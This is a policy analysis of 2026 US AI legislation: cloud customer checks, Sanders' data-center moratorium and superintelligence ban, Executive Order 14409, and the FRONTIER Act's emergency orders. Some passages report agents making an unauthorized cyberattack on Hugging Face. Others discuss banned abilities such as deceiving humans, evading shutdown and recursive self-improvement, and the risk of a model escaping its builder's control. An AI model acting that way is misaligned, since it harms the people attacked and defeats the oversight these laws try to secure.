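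Commerce's cloud rule of January 2024 had the same name as this scheme but a different design. It based identity checks on nationality, covering every foreign account however small, and used the amount of computing only to decide which training runs had to be reported. S. 5616 took the same approach as the rule. This approach suits the hackers that the 2021 order was about, since a hacker needs only one cheap server. For frontier AI, it covers many people who could not train such a model and leaves out the American companies that can. Much of the opposition to customer checks was opposition to this breadth.

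### Privacy, cost and business abroad

Commerce asked for views on the identity check in 2021, before the check was linked to AI training, and received 21 comments. It summarized them in its January 2024 proposal without identifying who made each objection. Most respondents expected substantial costs. Providers had no common practice for collecting customer data, though they normally collected an email address and a means of payment.

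Commerce accepted that the rule would cost some providers money, so it made the rule flexible. Each provider could match its program to its size, products and risks, a reseller could adopt the program of the provider it bought from, and a provider with good defenses against abuse could apply for an exemption. This flexibility would help small resellers, but it would also make the checks uneven, because a customer who failed one provider's check could try another provider with an easier one.

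The privacy objection concerned European and Californian laws that limit what companies may do with personal data. Commerce replied that the rule was consistent with these laws, either because they did not protect the information or because an exemption applied. It did drop the intrusive idea of collecting national identification numbers, and it required providers to limit access to the records. Still, two years of records on every foreign individual who rents a server is a large store of personal data and an attractive target for thieves. The objection is much weaker against Egan and Heim's version, because a check that began only at frontier scale would collect data almost entirely about companies.

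Some respondents warned that foreign customers would leave for providers based elsewhere, particularly if Commerce could suddenly bar a whole country. Commerce promised to consider, before imposing a restriction, whether it would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. It also agreed that the rule should not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. That exclusion made the rule cheaper for business and easier to avoid, since a customer might get the same service from a subsidiary abroad, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller of its parent's computing power.

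How likely customers are to leave American providers depends on how much computing they need. Almost any country has a company that rents out single servers. Tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place are much harder to find, and Heim and colleagues found that a few American providers held most of the suitable data centers outside China. A foreign developer of a frontier model would have had few alternatives in 2024. That advantage could shrink as other countries build their own data centers. Egan and Heim's call for matching rules abroad partly addresses this.

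Others doubted that the checks would work, since capable criminals can get around them with false documents or a stolen card. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, agreed that foreigners should not use American cloud services for cyberattacks, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that several flaws would make the proposed measures ineffective. The objection is a good one for hacking but weaker for AI, because someone training a frontier model has to pay for months of work by tens of thousands of chips, which is more than a stolen card would cover. A false identity could still work if a government or a large company backed it, so the rules on beneficial owners matter more for AI than for hacking.

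In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, opposed the reporting rule's use of computing thresholds to determine who must report. But when the only consequence is a quarterly email and a set of questions, a threshold that catches a harmless model does little damage. It would harm the developer far more if it determined whether a supplier had to refuse the model.

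## Halting data-center construction and large training runs until a regulator exists

Under Romney's bill, S. 5616, companies could have kept training and releasing models while a new office spent up to a year writing rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced two bills in 2026 that would instead halt work until federal rules exist. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop the construction of AI data centers, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop large training runs.

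### Which data centers would stop growing

Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on March 25, 2026, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. From the day it became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data center. A facility would count as one in either of two cases:

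- People use it to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill does not define.
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and its design allows it either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool its hardware with liquid.

The power and cooling test is needed because a half-finished building is not yet in use. An inspector could apply the test to the electrical plans without determining what the owner intends to run there.

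The freeze's power limits are low for AI. The Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe would draw more than 1.25 kilowatts per H100 chip. At that rate, 16 chips would bring a rack to the 20-kilowatt limit, and 16,000 would put a building over the 20-megawatt limit. Heim and colleagues estimate that 16,000 chips would take about seven months to perform 10^26 operations, so the freeze would cover many sites too small for frontier training. It might also cover a scientific supercomputer that never ran an AI model.

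Owners could not get below the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus among subsidiaries, because connected sites under common control count as one. Projects already under way would also have to stop, including one in Louisiana where, according to the bill's findings, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is building a data center the size of Manhattan.

Existing data centers could keep operating, and their customers could keep training. A company that already had 100,000 chips could start its largest run ever the day after enactment. The freeze would slow the growth of computing power but would not affect frontier models until developers needed bigger facilities than they had. In the meantime, it would favor the companies that already owned large data centers, since nobody could build a competing one. The bill does not define "upgrading." If the word includes replacing old chips with new ones, as seems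 likely, the owners' advantage would shrink as their hardware aged.

### What Congress would have to pass first

The freeze would last until Congress enacted one or more laws ensuring that:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- Workers benefit from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and share the companies' wealth with the public.
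- New or upgraded AI data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only where the affected communities can approve or reject them.

The new law would also have to end the freeze expressly.

S. 4214 contains no license, but construction could not resume until Congress created one. That license would be broader than any in the earlier proposals because it would apply to "AI products" with no compute threshold. A small company's photo-editing app would need approval, as would a frontier model. The bill's "safe and effective" standard is the one used to approve new drugs, and the sponsors do not explain how an agency would judge whether a chatbot is effective, or which agency would do it.

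A later law could repeal the freeze without meeting any of the bill's conditions, because one Congress cannot stop another from changing a statute. Today construction continues if Congress cannot agree on AI rules. Under S. 4214 it would stay frozen, and 41 senators could keep it that way by refusing to end debate.

The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, on matters including its finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the data. The reports would not cover a data center's customers, its computing capacity or the models trained there. They would have to include a certification that the data center had used no federal, state or local subsidies, which the owner of a subsidized site could not truthfully give.

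The bill sets no fine or prison term for building during the freeze. The Energy secretary could make future permits depend on compliance, and the government could presumably ask a court to halt the work. A large construction site is hard to hide, so it would be easier to detect than a training run.

### The export ban

S. 4214 would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to the ones Congress would have to pass. The sponsors wrote in their summary, *Section by Section*, that the ban would "promote global AI safety coordination." It would also keep American companies from avoiding the freeze by shipping their chips to new data centers abroad.

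Few countries, if any, could qualify on the first day. The United States itself would not yet have the required laws, which include rules on union labor and policies that prevent job losses from AI. Unless Commerce interpreted "comparable" very generously, the ban would cut off allies along with China. The warning from Nvidia's William Dally about driving buyers to other chip makers applies more strongly to S. 4214 than to controls aimed at a few adversaries, because the bill would push almost every foreign customer to Nvidia's competitors at once.

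The hardware definition covers semiconductors and anything that contains them, including ordinary computers and networking equipment. Whether a sale is legal would therefore depend on how the foreign buyer planned to use the product. Sellers would have to find that out, but the bill prescribes no procedure for checking customers. The ban applies to hardware that leaves the country or changes hands abroad, so a foreign company could still rent the same chips in an existing American data center.

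### The industry's objection to the freeze

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, opposed S. 4214 before Sanders introduced it. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, Cy McNeill, the group's senior director of federal affairs, said a moratorium would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and raise costs for families. He added that American data centers had supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023.

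Those totals describe data centers of every kind that were already running. The bill would close none of them, so the totals do not measure what the freeze would cost. The losses would fall on construction workers and towns expecting new sites. McNeill's point about internet capacity is better, because the freeze would cover a large new building with liquid cooling even if its owner planned to use it for ordinary cloud services.

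Sanders told reporters he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes AI would bring, and the sponsors presented the moratorium as a way to gain time for strong federal rules, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Days earlier, the White House had called for easier permits for data centers. Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) listed no cosponsors in the Senate and no action after the bill went to the Commerce Committee.

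### Two versions of the superintelligence ban

Sanders had focused on data centers, but on September 3 he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

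The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models advanced beyond their safeguards. Sanders and Casar presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

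Sanders introduced S. 5493 on September 23 and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Several accounts give September 3 as the date of introduction, but that day Sanders and Casar published only a short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and called the bill "forthcoming." The summary differs in several ways from the introduced bill, as described by The Standard and by Stan (2026) in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*.

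| | Summary of September 3 | Bill introduced September 23 and 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned for its abilities | A system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so | A system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks |
| Banned for its danger | A system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | A system able to destroy or disempower humanity |
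| Covered by the pause | "Advanced AI," with no definition | Systems with training compute of at least 10^25 operations |
| Required after the pause | Safety rules and model reviews | A charter for the company, plans before development, approval before deployment |

The change from "matches or exceeds" to "exceeds" makes a large difference. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which company president Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term often refers to AI that equals humans at most intellectual work. Under the September 3 wording, a prosecutor could have quoted Brockman to argue that Astra was already illegal.

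The later wording leaves more room for existing models but does not specify how to apply the test. Officials would have to list the domains, choose how to measure performance in each, and decide whether to compare systems with average people or experts. The choice of domains would determine whether a system that beats most people at most written tasks but cannot drive a car or fix a pipe is banned.

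### The pause, and how it would end

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law, and its threshold for covered systems would be a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's executive order. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, usually with little computing. Models already on the market could apparently stay there.

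The rule against modifying models could undermine the bill's purpose. If a developer discovered during the pause that its chatbot would help people make a weapon, the usual remedy would be more training, which the pause as The Standard describes it would forbid. The company could still withdraw the model or filter its answers, which might be enough.

The fine-tuning rule would also apply to people outside frontier companies. In December 2026 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, presented Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download, and invited users to fine-tune it. If its training took 10^25 operations, a hobbyist who fine-tuned it during a pause would be breaking the law, and officials would be unlikely to find out.

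The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The executive branch would therefore decide when to restart, whereas S. 4214 would leave that decision to Congress. The president would appoint the secretary, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*, a Hong Kong news report on the bill. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write lenient rules. Senators could also prolong it by refusing to confirm a nominee.

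The secretary would also adjust the 10^25 threshold every year. S. 2938 (the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill) and S. 5616 both left such changes to Congress. Annual adjustments would keep the rule closer to current technology, but they would also let a lenient secretary exempt most developers by raising the threshold.

### The charter and the approvals after it

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. The charter would be a license for the company, like the charter a bank needs before it can take deposits. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 also seems to call for this kind of license.

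The sponsors added controls on each model. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that a developer would submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. A chartered company would therefore have to return to the regulator for each model, which the framework did not clearly require. The article mentions approval only for deployment. If the department could also reject a plan, the bill would resemble the Center for AI Policy's training permit. Otherwise, developers would only be registering their training runs, and could still be refused approval to deploy the finished model.

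A board of experts would give the department scientific advice, and the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. According to Tom's Guide, it could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Unlike a deployment license, these orders could apply to a model that its developer used only internally, which S. 2938 does not regulate.

Even if Congress passed both of Sanders's bills, the data-center freeze would continue, because the charter and the approvals apply only to advanced AI. To end the freeze, S. 4214 requires federal approval of AI products in general and also sets conditions on jobs, wealth and utility bills.

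### Banned abilities short of superintelligence

Superintelligence as the bill defines it may be years away or may never exist, but the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which could affect companies much sooner. Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Casar told reporters it was critical that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

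Some of these abilities already exist. Agents have carried out an unauthorized cyberattack on Hugging Face, and any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. The breadth of the ban therefore depends on how the department defines each ability. A broad definition of deception would outlaw nearly every current model, while a sensible one would cover systems that mislead their own operators without being told to. S. 2938 lists similar behavior among its "adverse AI incidents," but only for the Energy Department to measure.

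The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a developer could sometimes repair a model and keep it. Removing an ability reliably is harder than training a model to refuse requests, since users who have the weights can often undo refusal training. A developer might also discover a banned ability only after paying for the whole training run.

### Prison, dissolution and lost assets

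According to Tom's Guide, company decision-makers and individuals acting without a company could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking certain provisions. Other employees could face a 10-year ban from the industry. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The "recklessly" standard covers more conduct than the Center for AI Policy's model law, which reserved its felonies mainly for people who acted knowingly. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Executives at the leading companies have publicly described the danger of losing control of their models, so a prosecutor would have little difficulty showing that they knew of the risk. The main dispute would then be whether their precautions were reasonable, and the department's rules would presumably be the best guide to that.

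A company could lose its charter from the department and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Losing the charter, by contrast, would end only a company's work on advanced AI. Dissolving a company like Google, which also offers search, phones and email, would be an extraordinary step, and a court might well hesitate to order it. For a company that does little besides AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, losing the charter would be nearly as bad as dissolution.

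### What the bills ask of cloud providers and chip sellers

Sanders's two bills would restrict computing more severely than any earlier proposal, but they would give compute suppliers almost no role in enforcement. S. 4214 would apply to anyone who builds or upgrades a data center, and its export ban would apply to hardware sellers. The bill would not require cloud providers to identify customers, report training runs or refuse service to anyone.

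The superintelligence bill puts its main duties on companies that develop or sell advanced AI. The sponsors' September 23 announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists no requirement that suppliers check customers or ask for a charter before providing computing power. Press accounts of the introduced bill do not report one either. The announcement mentions export controls only as one of the policies the United States should pursue to prevent superintelligence abroad.

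Cloud providers could still come under the bill in other ways. Several sell access to models that other companies developed, and they would need charters for that business if "sells" covers it. HK01 reports that the ban on superintelligence extends to owning or funding it, which would matter to a cloud company that had invested in a developer. Tom's Guide reports that the ban also covers acquiring and distributing it. A provider that knowingly rented chips for an illegal training run could also be prosecuted under the general federal law against aiding a crime.

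None of this would require a provider to ask what a customer was doing. During the pause, a provider could rent out about 6,000 H100s for two months, enough to reach 10^25 operations, without asking what they were for. The department would depend on its own inspectors, whistleblowers and the fear of prison to detect or deter secret runs. That might be enough for the best-known companies, since thousands of employees would know about a new model. It would work less well against a small or foreign-owned company renting chips under an unfamiliar name, the kind of customer that Egan and Heim's proposed checks were meant to identify. A rule that providers may not supply large amounts of computing during the pause would be simpler to follow than a check on licenses, because there would be no valid licenses to check.

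### Supporters inside and outside the companies

Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the superintelligence bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support shows that some employees of these companies are worried, but there are too few signatures to tell how common the worry is.

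The findings in Sanders's S. 4214 also quote a call by AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Their proposal is less strict than a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar's bill would temporarily pause advanced AI, but it has no procedure for allowing superintelligence later if scientists learned how to control it, so Congress would have to change the law.

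Some AI safety advocacy groups thought the bill went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. According to Common Dreams, Sanders told reporters he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel" as a parent and grandparent.

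### Pausing without an agreement with China

The main objection to both bills was that the United States would stop while China continued. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins," and that the United States was far ahead.

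Two of the industry leaders whom Sen. Bernie Sanders cites in favor of a slowdown made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too, so their statements don't support a pause by the United States alone. According to his office's press release for the data-center bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favored trying to slow down if other countries did.

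Sanders replied by citing the Cold War, telling the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan understood he had to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and negotiate a nuclear treaty, and that Americans could do the same with China. The comparison is a good argument for negotiating but a weaker one for pausing first. In the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, both sides agreed to destroy missiles and allow inspections, but Reagan did not give up his missiles while he waited for an agreement. A better argument for the sponsors is that a government with no legal power to stop its own companies cannot credibly promise another government that it will stop them.

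The two sides also disagree about the danger. If the first superintelligent system would escape its builder's control, building it before China does would protect nobody, and a pause in the US, which has the most advanced developers, would remove the nearest threat. If its owner could control it, a US pause alone might give a rival enormous power. Casar warned of both dangers, superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI." The pause is much easier to justify as protection against rogue AI than against the wrong humans, who may live in a country where the law does not apply.

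If Trump was right that the United States was far ahead, it could stop for some months without losing its lead while a department wrote rules. But the pause would end only when the department was ready, and the ban on superintelligence would not end at all, so in the long run the bill depends on other countries joining. The sponsors accept this. Their bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and export controls would put pressure on countries that refused. S. 4214 would apply that pressure immediately by withholding chips from countries without similar laws, though this would also harm allies, as already described.

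Others wanted an agreement with China first. Steinhauser had called on September 2 for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted basic inspections and safety standards. This approach would spare the United States the disadvantages of halting alone, but American developers would face no new limits until the two governments had agreed on how to check each other's data centers.

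Some companies offered voluntary restraint in the meantime. Casar rejected that approach in September, saying that letting companies decide how much risk to accept "is not how this works in any other industry." At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself (Phillips 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brockman wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Both proposals include some legal limits, but neither would stop all large training runs while officials wrote the rules. On December 2, Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor and again demanded the pause and the ban.

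## Testing, audits and emergency orders without a license

Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill would make developers wait for approval. Other plans from 2026 would let them proceed without it, relying on government testing, outside audits or an emergency power to intervene. President Trump chose voluntary testing in Executive Order 14409. In Congress, the most detailed alternative was the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce secretary order a developer to stop. None of the plans in the table would require approval, so none would make compute suppliers ask customers for proof of it.

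| Plan (2026) | Could officials stop a model? | Duties on compute suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | Not under the order | None |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Yes, by emergency order | None in advance; a supplier that knows of an order may have to stop helping |
| Secure AI Act (July) | No | None |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Yes, subject to a court challenge | None reported |

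### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." The definition does not depend on training compute or on dangers outside cybersecurity, so a model that could help design a virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

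The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early. The government's access would come before the release to those partners, so a developer that took part might wait considerably longer than 30 days to sell its model to the public.

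A developer could decline to take part without breaking any rule, and the order has no penalties. If a test revealed something alarming, officials would have no power under the order to delay the release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

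The order assigns no duties to chip makers, data centers or cloud providers. A presidential memorandum issued three days later told defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centers. The Congressional Research Service thought this work could include sharing information and joint testing.

### The argument that voluntary testing became a license

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that the administration built a licensing system anyway. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, its vice president for technology policy, relies on a sequence of events:

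- In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.
- On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model.
- On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and explained that the government had asked it to start that way.
- On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.
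- In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it.

Conner argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. He accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The order does not support his view, because a developer may still release any model without telling anyone. But the order's clause against licensing limits only section 3. Commerce acted against Anthropic under export control law, which the clause does not limit.

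Export controls gave officials their leverage. According to *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis by the center-right think tank American Action Forum, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, to avoid the risk of breaking the rule. Any developer with customers around the world could face the same problem.

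It is less certain that OpenAI gave way because of what had happened to Anthropic. Conner infers this from the timing. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news," so the company plainly wanted to release sooner, but it also sells to the Defense Department, which gave it other reasons to accept a 12-day delay. A developer that released a covered model against the government's wishes would be a better test, but Conner gives no example of one.

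Conner's complaint about procedure is more convincing. S. 5616, the Romney bill, would at least have made officials explain a prohibition and hear an appeal. Under the unpublished framework, the public cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike. Conner imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model as a "trusted partner" and refusing the Democrats. He has no evidence that anyone planned this, but nobody outside the process could rule it out. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

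### How the Great American AI Act became the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft two days after Trump signed the order. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire outside assessors to check it. The assessors would have needed a federal license, but the developers would not. Developers would have had 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk, and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists no power to suspend a model and mentions data centers only as a subject for government studies, one on security and another on liquid cooling.

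The sponsors broke up the draft because it also covered matters such as teacher training and research grants, and the whole would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes the act as part of the larger package.

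The new bill is stricter than the draft in some ways. It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and gives the Commerce secretary the emergency power. It also displaces fewer state laws. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written." Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

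### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer's duties grow with its total revenue and total AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
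| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether the safety framework is good enough |

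The registration rule is worded like a license, but the bill gives officials no power to reject a developer's filing. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details. A developer that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for most other violations. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would publish a list of registered developers. A cloud provider could check the list to see whether a customer renting tens of thousands of chips had registered, but the bill does not require it to.

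King points out that a developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A research company that had spent well over $10 billion but had nothing to sell would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit or registration. This could easily happen, since several prominent AI companies have raised money before they had products. King would move a company into the top tier if it met either test. He also objects that the under secretary may raise the 10^26 threshold but cannot lower it as algorithms improve.

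### What happens when an assessor finds a problem

The yearly audit of a large developer checks only whether the company follows its own safety framework. The licensed organizations that assess very large developers must judge whether a company's precautions are good enough that the benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

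The assessor would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months, and list any corrections it recommends. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about them, and the assessor would have seven more days to judge whether that is adequate. The under secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

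The bill does not clearly require the developer to make the corrections. Its list of violations covers refusing access, missing a report and misleading the under secretary, but not failing to make the corrections. The under secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, though the penalty clause does not mention those rules. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed assessors, welcomed the bill but asked for a change that would let the government push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent."

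King expects competition among assessors to reward good work. It might also reward leniency, because developers choose their own assessors and, as King notes, will avoid one known for being slow or expensive. The main safeguard is that Commerce must revoke an assessor's license if the models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer ignored it. An assessor with one or two very large clients might still hesitate to report problems to them.

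The bill also does little to set up the office that would supervise these measures. It mentions the under secretary's appointment only in its definitions and authorizes no budget, whereas the June draft would have given an existing Commerce center $100 million a year and special hiring powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for this.

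### The emergency order

The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The power covers every frontier developer, including a research company with no revenue. Of the bills without a license requirement that Congress has seen, this one gives the broadest power to stop a model, because it applies to training runs and to models that never leave the company. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, covers only deployment.

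The secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too imminent to wait, the secretary could skip the notice and explain why in writing. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. If the developer waited until the tenth day and the secretary took the full 30, that would leave five days to issue a final order. If the secretary issued no final order in that time, the restriction would end, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts.

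A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Until there is a final order, a court could lift the provisional one only on the ground that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer could lose up to 45 days of a large training run before a judge looked at the evidence. After that, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Long delays would be expensive, but the limits are much tighter than those in the Center for AI Policy's model law, under which a presidential emergency could last a year.

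The bill's definition of an emergency could cover disasters that are far off. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of disaster. Read literally, only the risk has to be present or impending, so a secretary could act against a model that might someday help with an attack. A court would probably give more weight to the word "imminent," but the sponsors could easily make the definition clearer.

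The sponsors also tried to prevent another episode like the one in June. Under the bill, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. This meets part of Conner's demand for procedure and review, but only when officials act because of such a risk. An administration that wanted to use export controls could say it was worried about foreign access to a valuable technology, and the courts would have to decide whether that was its real reason.

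Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note of November 5, describes a draft that Anthropic had shared privately with members of Congress. The draft sets similar limits on deaths and damage, but Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model. Anthropic, whose models had just been the target of export controls, has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval first. This step could delay action in an emergency, although judges can issue urgent orders within hours. The draft would also cover a company that trains very large models if it has either high revenue or high research spending, which avoids the gap King found in the FRONTIER Act.

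### What an order would mean for a cloud provider

The FRONTIER Act does not mention cloud providers, data centers or chip makers. It would not require them to report anything or check their customers unless they were also developers, as Google is. An emergency order could still apply to them, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who has "actual notice" of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the work it restricts. Courts use similar wording to decide who must obey an injunction.

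A cloud provider that knew of an order against a training run and kept supplying chips for it would probably fall under that clause and be subject to the $10 million fine. A chip maker that had sold the developer its hardware years earlier would have no ongoing supply to stop. S. 5616 has no such clause.

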